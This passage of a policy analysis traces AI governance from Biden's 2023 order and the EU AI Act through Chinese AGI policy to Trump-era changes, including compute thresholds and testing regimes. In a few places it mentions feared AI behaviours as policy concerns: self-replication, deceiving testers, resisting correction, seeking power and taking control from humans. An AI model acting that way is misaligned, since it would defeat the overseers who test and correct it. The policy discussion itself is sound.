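Biden gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing these models or intended to. The companies had to report their current and planned training runs, who held the model's weights (its learned parameters) and how they protected those weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued guidance on such tests, companies had to disclose any they had run on certain subjects, including biological weapons and self-replication.

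The order did not require companies to run the tests, so a developer that had never checked whether its model could copy itself would have had nothing to report. It also gave officials no power to delay or forbid a release. But companies had to report training that was planned or under way, so the government could learn about a model months before the public did.

The commerce secretary was to decide which models the duty covered and update the criteria as needed. In the meantime, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could theoretically perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days.

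#### The legal basis

A president needs authority from Congress to impose a duty like this on companies. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The order presents the reports as a way to ensure the country has a continuous supply of safe and reliable AI. That is a plausible reason to collect information from an industry, but it would have been a much weaker basis for a licensing system, which may be why Biden did not attempt one.

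He used another law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, for planned rules that would require American cloud companies to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large model that could be useful for cyberattacks. Congress had written both laws for other purposes and passed no statute to make the reporting duty permanent. The duty therefore depended on an order that the next president could revoke, as Donald Trump did in January 2025.

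### The US AI Safety Institute

In London on 1 November 2023, Vice-President Kamala Harris announced a safety institute, which the order had not mentioned. The Commerce Department set it up inside NIST, which develops technical standards and does not regulate companies. The order had already given NIST related work, such as writing guidelines for red-team tests.

Like its British counterpart, the institute needed companies' consent to test their models. A company training a model above the American compute threshold had to tell the government about its own tests but could refuse to let the government run any. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute also wanted to lead an international network on the science of AI safety, according to its strategic vision, quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme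 AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024).

### From the research plan to the security memorandum

The White House mentioned general AI by name in its May 2023 update to the national research plan. The plan kept general-purpose AI as a research goal, as the 2016 and 2019 versions had, and listed existential risk from general AI among the long-term risks. It set research priorities but imposed no duties on developers.

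On 24 October 2024, Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which his 2023 executive order on AI had required. It runs to nearly 40 pages, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. The memorandum refers to "increasingly general-purpose" systems instead of AGI, and it assigns dozens of tasks to named agencies, most of them with deadlines.

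The AI Safety Institute became the government's main point of contact with developers. Within 180 days it was to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to cover whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious behaviour autonomously, or automate the development of other models with dangerous abilities. The last of these is close to the self-improving software described in the 2016 research plan.

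The institute also had to report to the president at least once a year on what its assessments had found, whether the models needed further safeguards, and whether the testing methods were good enough. The 2016 council had wanted regular reports on milestones but gave less detail about what they should contain. The National Security Agency was to run classified tests for cyberattacks, and the Department of Energy was to run them for nuclear risks.

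The memorandum had two weaknesses. The institute's tests remained voluntary and "subject to private sector cooperation", and its 180 days ran until 22 April 2025, three months after Biden's term ended. The memorandum was also as much about using AI as testing it. Biden warned that the country risked losing ground to strategic competitors if agencies did not adopt the technology quickly and responsibly. An agency that plans to rely on a model has good reason to test it, but may be reluctant to accept that it failed.

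### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's legislators agreed on the AI Act on 9 December 2023 and published it on 12 July 2024, according to European Sources Online. In the 2022 drafts, duties for general-purpose systems depended on whether customers might use the systems in high-risk ways, but the final Act regulates the models themselves. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists three duties for all developers of these models: drawing up technical documentation, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties.

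The Act defines systemic risk as risk that comes from a model's "high-impact capabilities", can spread widely, and has a significant effect on the EU market, through either the model's reach or actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the ones recorded in the most advanced models. Read literally, this would include only the leading model and its equals, and each would stop qualifying when a better one appeared.

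A compute threshold makes the definition easier to apply. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, officials presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission and may argue that the presumption is wrong. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

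The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 55* then requires the developer to:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including any that arise during development;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

*Recital 114*, an introductory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that developers should evaluate models, especially before first putting them on the market.

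#### Control and human intent

Recital 110 of the EU AI Act includes loss of control among its examples of systemic risk. It repeats the Bletchley Declaration's phrase about control and human intent, bringing the cautious wording of a non-binding declaration into a statute within months. It also lists models that copy themselves or train other models. The legislators attributed these concerns to "international approaches".

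A recital creates no duty by itself, but this one has more effect than the European Parliament's 2017 recital because Article 55 obliges developers to assess systemic risks, and courts and officials can use the recital to decide which risks count as systemic. A developer that ignored the possibility of its model replicating itself would struggle to argue that this was irrelevant.

The term's breadth is a drawback. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, applied the Act's definition to 86 academic papers and found 13 categories of risk, including control, discrimination, environmental damage and harm to animals. They did not judge how plausible each risk was. A developer with a limited budget might concentrate on the risks that were easiest to measure, so later guidance about priorities was important.

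| | Executive Order 14110 | EU rules on systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Presidential order under older laws | Statute |
| Main compute threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Effect of exceeding it | Duty to report | Presumption that the developer can contest |
| Loss of control | Example in a definition | Example in a recital |
| Testing | Report results | Test the model and reduce risks |
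| Dangerous models below the threshold | Outside the interim duty | Commission can designate them |

### A worked example

Training a standard language model takes about six operations for every parameter and every token (a word or part of a word). About two of these go into making a prediction and four into working out how to adjust the parameter. The European Commission (2025) gives developers the resulting formula:

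training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's Llama team describes a model with 405 billion parameters that it trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The calculation is:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

This agrees with the team's own figure. It is almost four times the EU threshold but 38 percent of the American one. European officials would presume that the model posed a systemic risk, whereas the interim American rule would not have required a report. Meta would have needed to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations.

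### Is compute a good measure?

Training compute can be a misleading measure of a model's capability. Meta trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on roughly 15 trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds. This model scored 46.7 percent on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, while a version of GPT-4 scored 41.4 percent. The largest Llama model used six times the compute and scored 51.1 percent.

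The small models did well partly because Meta trained them on far more data than was compute-efficient for their size, and used the largest model to improve them after their initial training. The second technique reveals a gap in how the European Commission counts training compute. In distillation, a small model learns from a larger "parent", and the Commission lets developers leave out the compute that trained the parent. They must count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, but this is usually a much smaller amount. A small model can therefore gain abilities from a model trained with far more compute while its own total stays low.

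Neither threshold counts computation done after training. From September 2024, OpenAI's o1 models used such computation to work through problems at length before answering, and they did better when they had more time.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated, because better methods let developers build some dangerous models with too little compute to reach it. As chips become cheaper, the threshold also captures models that are no longer remarkable. The European Commission has estimated that reaching 10²⁵ operations costs tens of millions of euros, which a large company can easily afford even if its models are far behind the most capable ones.

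Errors in measuring training compute are a smaller problem, because a model just above the threshold of 10²⁵ operations is unlikely to be much more dangerous than one just below it. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent, so a developer could honestly report 8 × 10²⁴ operations for a model that had used slightly more than 10²⁵.

The legislators anticipated several of these objections. In Recital 111 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, they called compute only "one of the relevant approximations" of capability, and wanted the Commission to adjust the threshold and supplement it with benchmarks. The American rules set a threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than the general one, to account for the type of data as well as the amount of compute.

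Developers can also estimate compute before training begins, whereas they can test capabilities only once a model exists. The same recital notes that people may understand a model's full abilities better only after its release. With a compute threshold, officials can identify the few companies to contact while there is still time to prepare tests.

A training-compute threshold is a reasonable way to decide which models to examine first, provided officials can correct its mistakes. The EU let the Commission exempt a harmless model above the threshold and add a dangerous one below it. Under the American interim rule, developers did not have to report a model below the threshold, whatever it could do, until the commerce secretary changed the criteria. The 2024 memorandum partly filled this gap by defining frontier models by their performance on benchmarks, but only for voluntary testing.

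### The Senate roadmap

In May 2024, four senators took up AGI directly in the US Senate's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a roadmap for the Senate's committees. The senators, Democrats Chuck Schumer and Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, had held private briefings and nine forums on AI, according to *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024).

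In the passage on AGI, which Wasil and Durgin quote, the senators noted that people disagreed about what AGI was and how to tell when someone had achieved it. They encouraged committees to define it better with experts' help, assess how likely it was and how large its risks would be, and then develop "an appropriate policy framework". The passage is an acknowledgement, since it required nothing of the committees and set no deadline.

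Starting with a definition has some merit, because forecasts of AGI are difficult to compare if one forecaster means a machine that matches a competent office worker and another means one that can outdo every scientist. But legislators who wait for agreement on a definition could wait a very long time. The British science office had warned against focusing on the concept for a related reason, and Biden's order had already shown that a government could write rules about dangerous abilities without defining AGI. Another group of senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, took that approach in 2024 with a framework on extreme risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons.

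IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the roadmap called for at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation, a figure from the national security commission, but contained few explicit guardrails.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went much further on 19 November 2024. In the first of 32 recommendations, it urged Congress to fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to and acquire AGI. According to MeriTalk, the commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains, which would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The first part of this definition describes general AI, but the quoted part is closer to superintelligence.

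The 2021 national security commission had also wanted the United States to work towards general AI, but it thought breakthroughs were decades away. The new recommendation treated AGI as the goal of a competition already under way. It also asked the defence secretary to give AI projects the highest priority rating for scarce supplies, under a system based on the Defense Production Act, the law Biden had used to collect safety reports. The recommendation set no condition about keeping AGI under control.

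Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* noted that the commission gave no specific funding plans. But the political setting was favourable. Axios (2025) reported broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, at a time when neither Congress nor the new administration intended to regulate AI much.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project is weak in two respects. First, the physicists of the 1940s knew what a bomb was and could tell whether it had worked. The senators had found six months earlier that people did not agree on how to recognize AGI. Second, the evidence for a race is questionable. Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission, pointed to rapid Chinese progress towards AGI, but The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, called the commission's evidence "threadbare". The Manhattan Project began partly out of fear of a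 German bomb, but Allied investigators later found that Germany had been nowhere near building one. Whether the United States needed to race in 2024 depended heavily on what the Chinese government was trying to build.

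## General AI in Chinese policy, 2017 to 2026

Chinese officials have wanted to lead the world in AI since 2017. It is harder to tell whether they have also wanted general AI, partly because the Chinese term for it can mean something much more modest. The American commission that called for a Manhattan Project in 2024 assumed that China was racing towards AGI. Chinese officials have been clearer about the danger of losing control of AI, though mostly since 2024.

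### The plan of 2017

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017, 16 months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The table lists the plan's targets, based on the English translation by Creemers, Webster and colleagues (*Full Translation*, 2017).

| Date | China's standing | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules and safety |
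|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First AI laws; an ability to assess and control AI security |
| 2030 | The world's primary centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws and norms |

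The core industry would have to grow almost sevenfold in ten years. But none of the targets requires general AI. China could reach the industrial ones with narrow systems such as voice and image recognition, in which the State Council already considered the country a world leader.

General AI appears, if at all, in the plan's list of eight fields of basic theory, which include swarm intelligence and quantum computing. Under the first field, big data, the State Council included models and theories of data-driven *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which Creemers and colleagues translated as "common AI" and others as "AGI". The State Council was more openly ambitious about hybrid intelligence, in which people and machines work together, and wanted learning and reflection in that field to "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". That goal does not necessarily require general AI, since a doctor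 working with a diagnostic program can outperform the doctor alone without the program having general intelligence.

The plan therefore acknowledges general AI only weakly at most, as one research topic among dozens. If the term is translated as "common AI", the plan contains almost nothing on the subject. Unlike the German government and the House of Lords committee a year later, the State Council did not exclude or postpone general AI, but it gave the subject less space than the White House had in its 2016 research plan.

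The State Council wanted AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable". It asked for an early warning system, rules holding designers accountable, and tests that accounted for a system's complexity, uncertainty and interpretability. It also set up an office in the Ministry of Science and Technology to carry out the plan, with annual assessments. Western strategies of the time rarely promised an ability to control AI by a given year. However, the State Council's stated concerns were mostly about society, and officials were to concentrate on jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term.

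One possible exception is "robot alienation", which the State Council listed among the problems that countries should study together. The drafters did not explain the phrase. In Marxist writing, alienation can mean that things people have made come to dominate them, so the phrase may refer to something like loss of control.

"Controllable" is ambiguous too. It can mean that people can control what an AI model does, or that China can build and run the technology without depending on foreign suppliers. Xi Jinping, China's leader, used the second sense in 2025 when he called for "autonomous and controllable" AI hardware and software.

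### One phrase, three translations

*Rengong zhineng* means artificial intelligence, and *tongyong* means roughly "for general use". Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, gives three English translations of *tongyong rengong zhineng*: "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" and "general-purpose artificial intelligence". Chinese officials also use *tongyong* for general-purpose chips, so the word doesn't necessarily imply human-level intelligence.

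Definitions in the official press do not settle whether the term should be translated as "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". *Economic Daily*, a state newspaper, defined it in 2023 as AI with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, contrasted it with specialized AI that can do only certain tasks. Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, takes this contrast as a sign that the party meant something like general-purpose AI. But in the passage that Chan quotes, *People's Daily* also called the technology "strong AI" and compared its reasoning to a person's. Its example was a system that combines text, images and speech, then uses what it has learned to solve a new problem. The large models of 2023 could do a little of this, though not as fully as people can, so the definition fits either translation.

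Specialists within Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have also reached different answers. In a note to Zhu's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, CSET's translators explained that they chose "general purpose AI" because of how Chinese writers usually use the term. But another CSET study says that China announced in its 2017 plan that it intended to create AGI.

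Context is usually the best guide to what *tongyong* AI means. In 2019 the newspaper of China's national prosecutors published an opinion piece about who would be criminally responsible for the acts of *tongyong* AI robots. That question makes most sense if the robots act much as people do. When officials discuss *tongyong* AI for a bank's customer service, they are more likely to mean a large language model.

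### The Politburo's sentence of April 2023

The translation of *tongyong rengong zhineng* matters most for a sentence from 28 April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. The Politburo, the Communist Party's 24-member leading body, said that officials should attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, build an environment for innovation and attach importance to preventing risks.

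If the term means AGI, China's leaders told officials to develop machines with the full range of human abilities and to guard against the dangers. If it means general-purpose AI, they told officials to catch up with ChatGPT and avoid the problems it might cause. Journalists tended to interpret the term as AGI. Jiang and Feng, in *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*, reported that the leaders had publicly expressed concern about AGI. Irene and Westgarth, in *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance*, asked in a heading whether Xi was a "doomer", someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe.

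The setting favours the more modest reading. The meeting was about the economy, as the title of Xinhua's *Xi presides over meeting on economic work* (2023) indicates, and the sentence on AI follows others on electric vehicles, charging stations and energy storage. It does not identify any specific risk, so it is poor evidence that the Politburo was worried about superintelligence. The risks could just as well have been political, since a chatbot can give answers that the party forbids. Still, according to Heide, the Politburo had never before promoted *tongyong* AI in the official summary of a meeting.

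### Beijing's measures

Within weeks, the city of Beijing issued measures to promote the field. The city is home to many of China's leading AI companies and institutes, so its policies matter nationally. The official English text of the measures (Beijing Municipal Government, 2023) uses the term "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)". CSET's translation of the *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+" (2024-2025)* (2024) uses "General Purpose Artificial Intelligence".

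There are 21 measures: three on computing power, three on data, five on large models and related research, six on applications and four on supervision. The city wanted to use "AGI technologies" in government services, medical diagnosis, investment advice and self-driving cars, and to answer customers' questions. These uses don't seem to require machines that equal people at every task. In most of the measures, replacing "AGI" with "large models" would change very little.

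In Measure 11, however, the city promised to work on basic theories of *tongyong* AI and to explore new routes to it through general intelligent agents, "embodied" intelligence (AI with a robot's body) and brain-inspired systems. The drafters probably meant something closer to general AI here, even if they used the modest meaning elsewhere. Beijing's companies were already building large models, so there would have been less need for new routes if the term meant only those.

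The city planned to pool and subsidize computing power, partly through a partnership between Alibaba's cloud business and a local supercomputing centre. Heide notes that officials called the need for computing power "urgent", probably because the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips. On safety, officials wanted independent non-profit bodies to develop ways to evaluate models, and they required security assessments of models that could influence public opinion on a large scale. They also supported work on "intent alignment", which does not imply a belief that AGI is near, since companies also want customer service chatbots to follow instructions.

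### Warnings about loss of control

In October 2023, China launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, which proposed testing AI systems based on their risk and supported talks on an international institution under the United Nations. Two weeks later, China signed the Bletchley Declaration. The State Council had made plans in June to send a comprehensive AI law to the legislature, but Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* reported that a first draft might not appear until late 2024. Xi was still calling for new AI laws in April 2025.

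Standards moved faster than legislation. In early 2024 TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, issued security requirements for generative AI. Wasil and Durgin quote an instruction that companies should pay close attention to long-term risks and be cautious with models able to deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. TC260 did not say how a company should test for these abilities or what to do if it found them. It was much more exact about forbidden content, requiring companies to suspend a user who entered illegal or "unhealthy" information three times in a row or five times in a day.

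In July 2024 the party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets the direction of economic and social reform. In its decision, the committee told the government to set up a system for overseeing AI safety. The instruction appears in a passage on public safety that also covers disasters, food and medicines. It does not mention general AI or specify which office would run the system or what powers it would have. The only deadline was 2029, the date for all the decision's reforms. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the committee might have been thinking of accidents, cyberattacks, subversive content or all three.

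TC260 was more explicit in its AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024. One risk it listed was that AI might become uncontrollable in the future. A system might obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. This describes active loss of control in stronger terms than the Bletchley Declaration did. But by including self-awareness, the committee mixed up control with consciousness, as British and American officials had.

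The committee also recommended that the authorities register AI systems above a threshold of computing and reasoning capacity. It gave no figure for the threshold, unlike the American order and the EU's AI Act. The framework was guidance, so it acknowledged the issue of control and proposed registration but imposed no requirements.

In version 2.0, issued in September 2025, TC260 moved loss of control from the list of risks to the opening principles. The new principle was to prevent any loss of control, including one that could threaten human survival, and to keep AI under human control. Although the document was still guidance, its language was as serious as that used by Western governments in 2023, and it came when American policy was moving away from such warnings.

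Chinese officials therefore acknowledged loss of control without first deciding whether general AI was coming, much as the British science office had advised.

### "AI Plus" and the new five-year plan

On 25 April 2025, Xi devoted a Politburo study session to AI for the first time since 2018. According to the official account, translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi wanted AI development to be self-reliant and "strongly oriented toward applications". He also asked officials to monitor AI's risks.

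In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on the session, Helen Toner of CSET noted that the official account does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It also leaves out large language models, reasoning models and agents, which makes the omission of AGI harder to interpret. The government was plainly interested in large language models in 2025, so the account evidently leaves out even subjects that mattered to the government.

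Four months later the State Council issued its "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. It aimed for adoption of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, with a further milestone in 2035. The State Council expected AI to transform production and daily life, but the plan did not mention AGI by name. As in 2017, China could meet the targets with systems far short of general AI.

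The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which the legislature approved in March 2026, contains the disputed term. In a sentence reproduced in the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, the government encourages innovation in agents, embodied intelligence, swarm intelligence and systems that handle several kinds of data, and says it will explore development paths for *tongyong rengong zhineng*.

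Other forum members questioned the post's title. One pointed out that the phrase had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and might mean only general-purpose AI. The original poster thought a five-year plan mattered more than earlier documents because provincial leaders' promotions usually depend partly on the plan's priorities.

The wording is close to Beijing's eleventh measure of 2023, which also combined agents and embodied intelligence with new paths to *tongyong* AI. National planners had apparently taken up a local research aim. "General AI" is probably the better translation here, for the same reason as in Beijing's measure. But "explore" is a weak verb for a national priority, and the phrase takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document and sets no target.

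### The dialogue with the United States

American and Chinese officials resumed formal talks on AI in May 2026 after a gap of about two years, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (2026). In September they discussed AI during trade negotiations in the United States. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

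Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and on a channel for communicating about incidents. Their announcements were almost identical except for the name of the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents".

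Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that the two presidents had also agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The Chinese announcement does not support this. Like Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), it refers only to AI. "Super intelligence" was Washington's new name for AI in general, so the agreement is not evidence that either government expected superintelligence soon.

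The agreement comes closer to a binding commitment to act than most of China's earlier statements on AI risk, because it creates a new channel for reporting incidents. Its usefulness depends on what counts as an incident, and the published sentences do not say which events either side must report. Officials would presumably report a model that had escaped and was spreading across foreign networks. They might be much less willing to report one that had deceived its testers in a company laboratory, although that earlier warning could be more valuable.

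During the visit, Xi said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). The next exchange was due in November. In the middle of that month, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning again called for international cooperation on AI governance, EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* reported.

China was also building its own institution. At the 2026 World AI Conference, Xi promoted WAICO, a new body with headquarters in Shanghai. It had 29 founding signatories, but no major Western democracy had joined. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes WAICO as an effort to provide infrastructure and skills, mainly to developing countries.

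### Is Beijing racing for AGI?

Analysts who have read the same documents disagree about what the Chinese government wants. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, makes the strongest claim in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025). It argues that general AI has gradually become an explicit national goal, and that Beijing pursues advanced research and wide adoption together because each supports the other.

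Its evidence begins with the research list of 2017 and a 2018 speech in which Xi told scientists to venture into AI's unexplored frontiers. It then describes local programmes. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for *tongyong* AI and offered subsidies to competition winners. A contest in Inner Mongolia attracted more than 120 companies. Shanghai issued a notice in 2025 that divided the subject into five fields.

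Much of this depends on translating *tongyong* as "AGI" every time. The contests in Anhui and Inner Mongolia were for innovative applications, so they fit the modest meaning at least as well. The Jamestown Foundation also treats "AI Plus" as a plan for "applied AGI", although the State Council never used the term there. A plan to put AI agents in offices and factories is not enough to show that a government wants a machine equal to a person.

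The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence is better evidence. Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision researcher who had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles, founded it in 2020 with support from the city and two national ministries. Its task is to build agents with people's core cognitive abilities, which is general AI however the term is translated. The CSET study also found that, while most scientific papers from 2018 to 2022 were about routine applications, a significant number dealt with technologies that could lead to general AI.

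Kyle Chan thinks Beijing gives priority to applications but accepts that such institutes exist. Chan also quotes the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, who openly say they are aiming for AGI, and finds it puzzling that officials do not share their enthusiasm. In their plans, officials set dates for adopting AI but not for breakthroughs in its abilities, and they treat AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which no country "won". Chinese researchers also tend to think that China could quickly catch up if the United States reached AGI first.

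Chan then asks how a government in a hurry would behave, and picks out three signs:

- It would import as many advanced Nvidia chips as it could. Beijing has limited imports to protect its own chip industry.
- It would take over companies' data centres and concentrate the computing power. Beijing has left them with the companies.
- It would stop companies from publishing their best models. Beijing has encouraged them to publish.

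This is a better test than counting mentions of AGI, because these choices involve trade-offs. The first sign, limiting chip imports, is the most persuasive. A government that expected AGI within two or three years would be foolish to turn away chips to help a domestic industry that might need ten to catch up. But a government preparing for a 15-year race might do so. Limiting imports is therefore evidence against a short-term push for AGI, but not against AGI as a long-term goal.

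Later events support Chan on computing power. DigiChina's *Forum* on the five-year plan describes the government's order to coordinate data-centre construction as a way to stop local officials from wasting money on projects with too few customers. The evidence on open models has become more mixed. The Asia Society found that the heads of Chinese laboratories reported no pressure to stop publishing models in 2026, but also noted reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones.

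Heavy spending on applications does not settle the dispute either. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* argues that exposing AI to real problems in a city is a route to general AI. If so, a government could pursue general AI by putting robots in factories. But almost any AI policy would then count as part of a race, including Germany's policy of sending "AI trainers" to smaller firms.

The word "race" also obscures the difference between trying to lead in AI and racing to build general AI. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, written as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic, quotes OpenAI's claim that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030". This fairly describes the State Council's target for 2030, but the target is leadership in AI as a whole. A country can pursue that without believing that general AI is close or that the first country to build it will dominate the rest.

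Published evidence indicates that the state has funded some research on general AI, and that the national plan has included a brief mention of it since March 2026. It does not show a central programme with a budget and a deadline for AGI. Chan adds that a government trying to hide such a programme would probably discourage officials and companies from discussing AGI so freely. This argument is weak because open discussion at companies would not expose a secret military project. But the American commission needed positive evidence of a race, and public Chinese documents provide little.

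## The United States since 2025: from safety rules to "Super Intelligence"

The American government has twice changed how it presents AI since the end of 2024. In January 2025 a new president replaced safety with "dominance" as the theme of federal policy. In 2026 his officials began asking to examine new models before release, made one company withdraw two of them, and then renamed AI "Super Intelligence". The earlier measures had more effect on what developers could do than the new name, which attracted the most attention.

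### The end of the reporting duty

Donald Trump revoked Biden's main AI order, Executive Order 14110, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Developers no longer had to tell the government about their largest training runs. In September 2024, the Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule, so the new administration had no regulation to repeal.

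Three days later, Trump signed the order that called for an AI Action Plan. The order's stated policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Officials were to review actions taken under Biden's order and undo any that hindered that policy. In February, Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

In a later order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry". This is a great exaggeration, at least for frontier models, because developers had to report to the government but didn't need permission to train or release a model. The government therefore gave up mainly information in January 2025.

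### The safety institute becomes CAISI

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The institute had never had the power to limit developers, because it tested their models only with their consent.

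CAISI kept much of its earlier work under the new name. It stayed inside NIST, the standards agency, remained the companies' main contact in government, and could still make voluntary testing agreements. Lutnick also wanted it to examine foreign models for hidden "backdoors" and to resist burdensome regulation of American technology abroad.

Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Requiring risks to be "demonstrable" favours some dangers over others, because a tester can show that an existing model gives useful instructions for growing a virus but cannot easily show that a future model would resist correction. His examples did not include loss of control, one of the four subjects that Britain had assigned to its own institute, although nothing in his announcement stopped CAISI from studying it.

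### The AI Action Plan

The White House published the Action Plan in July 2025, with more than 90 proposed measures on innovation, infrastructure and international policy. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes the plan's aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence, or warn about losing control of AI. It nevertheless predicts enormous changes, which it compares to an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance happening together.

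America's AI Action Plan comes closest to the problem of control in a passage on research. It says that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood", so nobody can reliably predict what a particular system will do. Because this makes the systems hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake, the plan proposes a research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The programme would cover interpretability (working out why a model produces its outputs), control and resistance to attack. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence made a similar argument in 2021. Both arguments do little to address systems that behave well only at first.

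The plan is more specific about testing. CAISI was to work with developers and other agencies to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and was also to evaluate Chinese models. Agencies were to recruit leading AI researchers. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers, which would make it harder to use a model's advice to build a biological weapon.

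These provisions are operative in a modest way, because they give tasks to named bodies, but the one on testing has no budget or deadline and puts no duty on developers. In substance, the plan's section on testing is much closer to Biden's 2024 memorandum than to the 2017 strategies that never raised general AI, though a word count would group the plan with those strategies. The memorandum had also relied on voluntary tests for weapons and cyberattacks. The main thing dropped was Biden's instruction to test whether a model could act maliciously on its own or automate the development of other dangerous models.

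### Congress names AGI, and Trump turns on state laws

Congress was more willing to use the term AGI. The defence authorization act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, required the defence secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the second most senior military officer were to lead it. The committee must study technologies that could lead to AGI, follow rival countries' progress towards it, and propose how the department should adopt and govern such systems, including how people could override them. It must report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

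The 2024 Senate roadmap had only encouraged committees to think about AGI. The defence act creates a committee and sets a date, which makes it one of the clearest operative provisions on general AI in the American documents. But the committee deals with the military's own use of AI and has no authority over a company that builds AGI for civilian customers, which is how AGI would most probably arrive.

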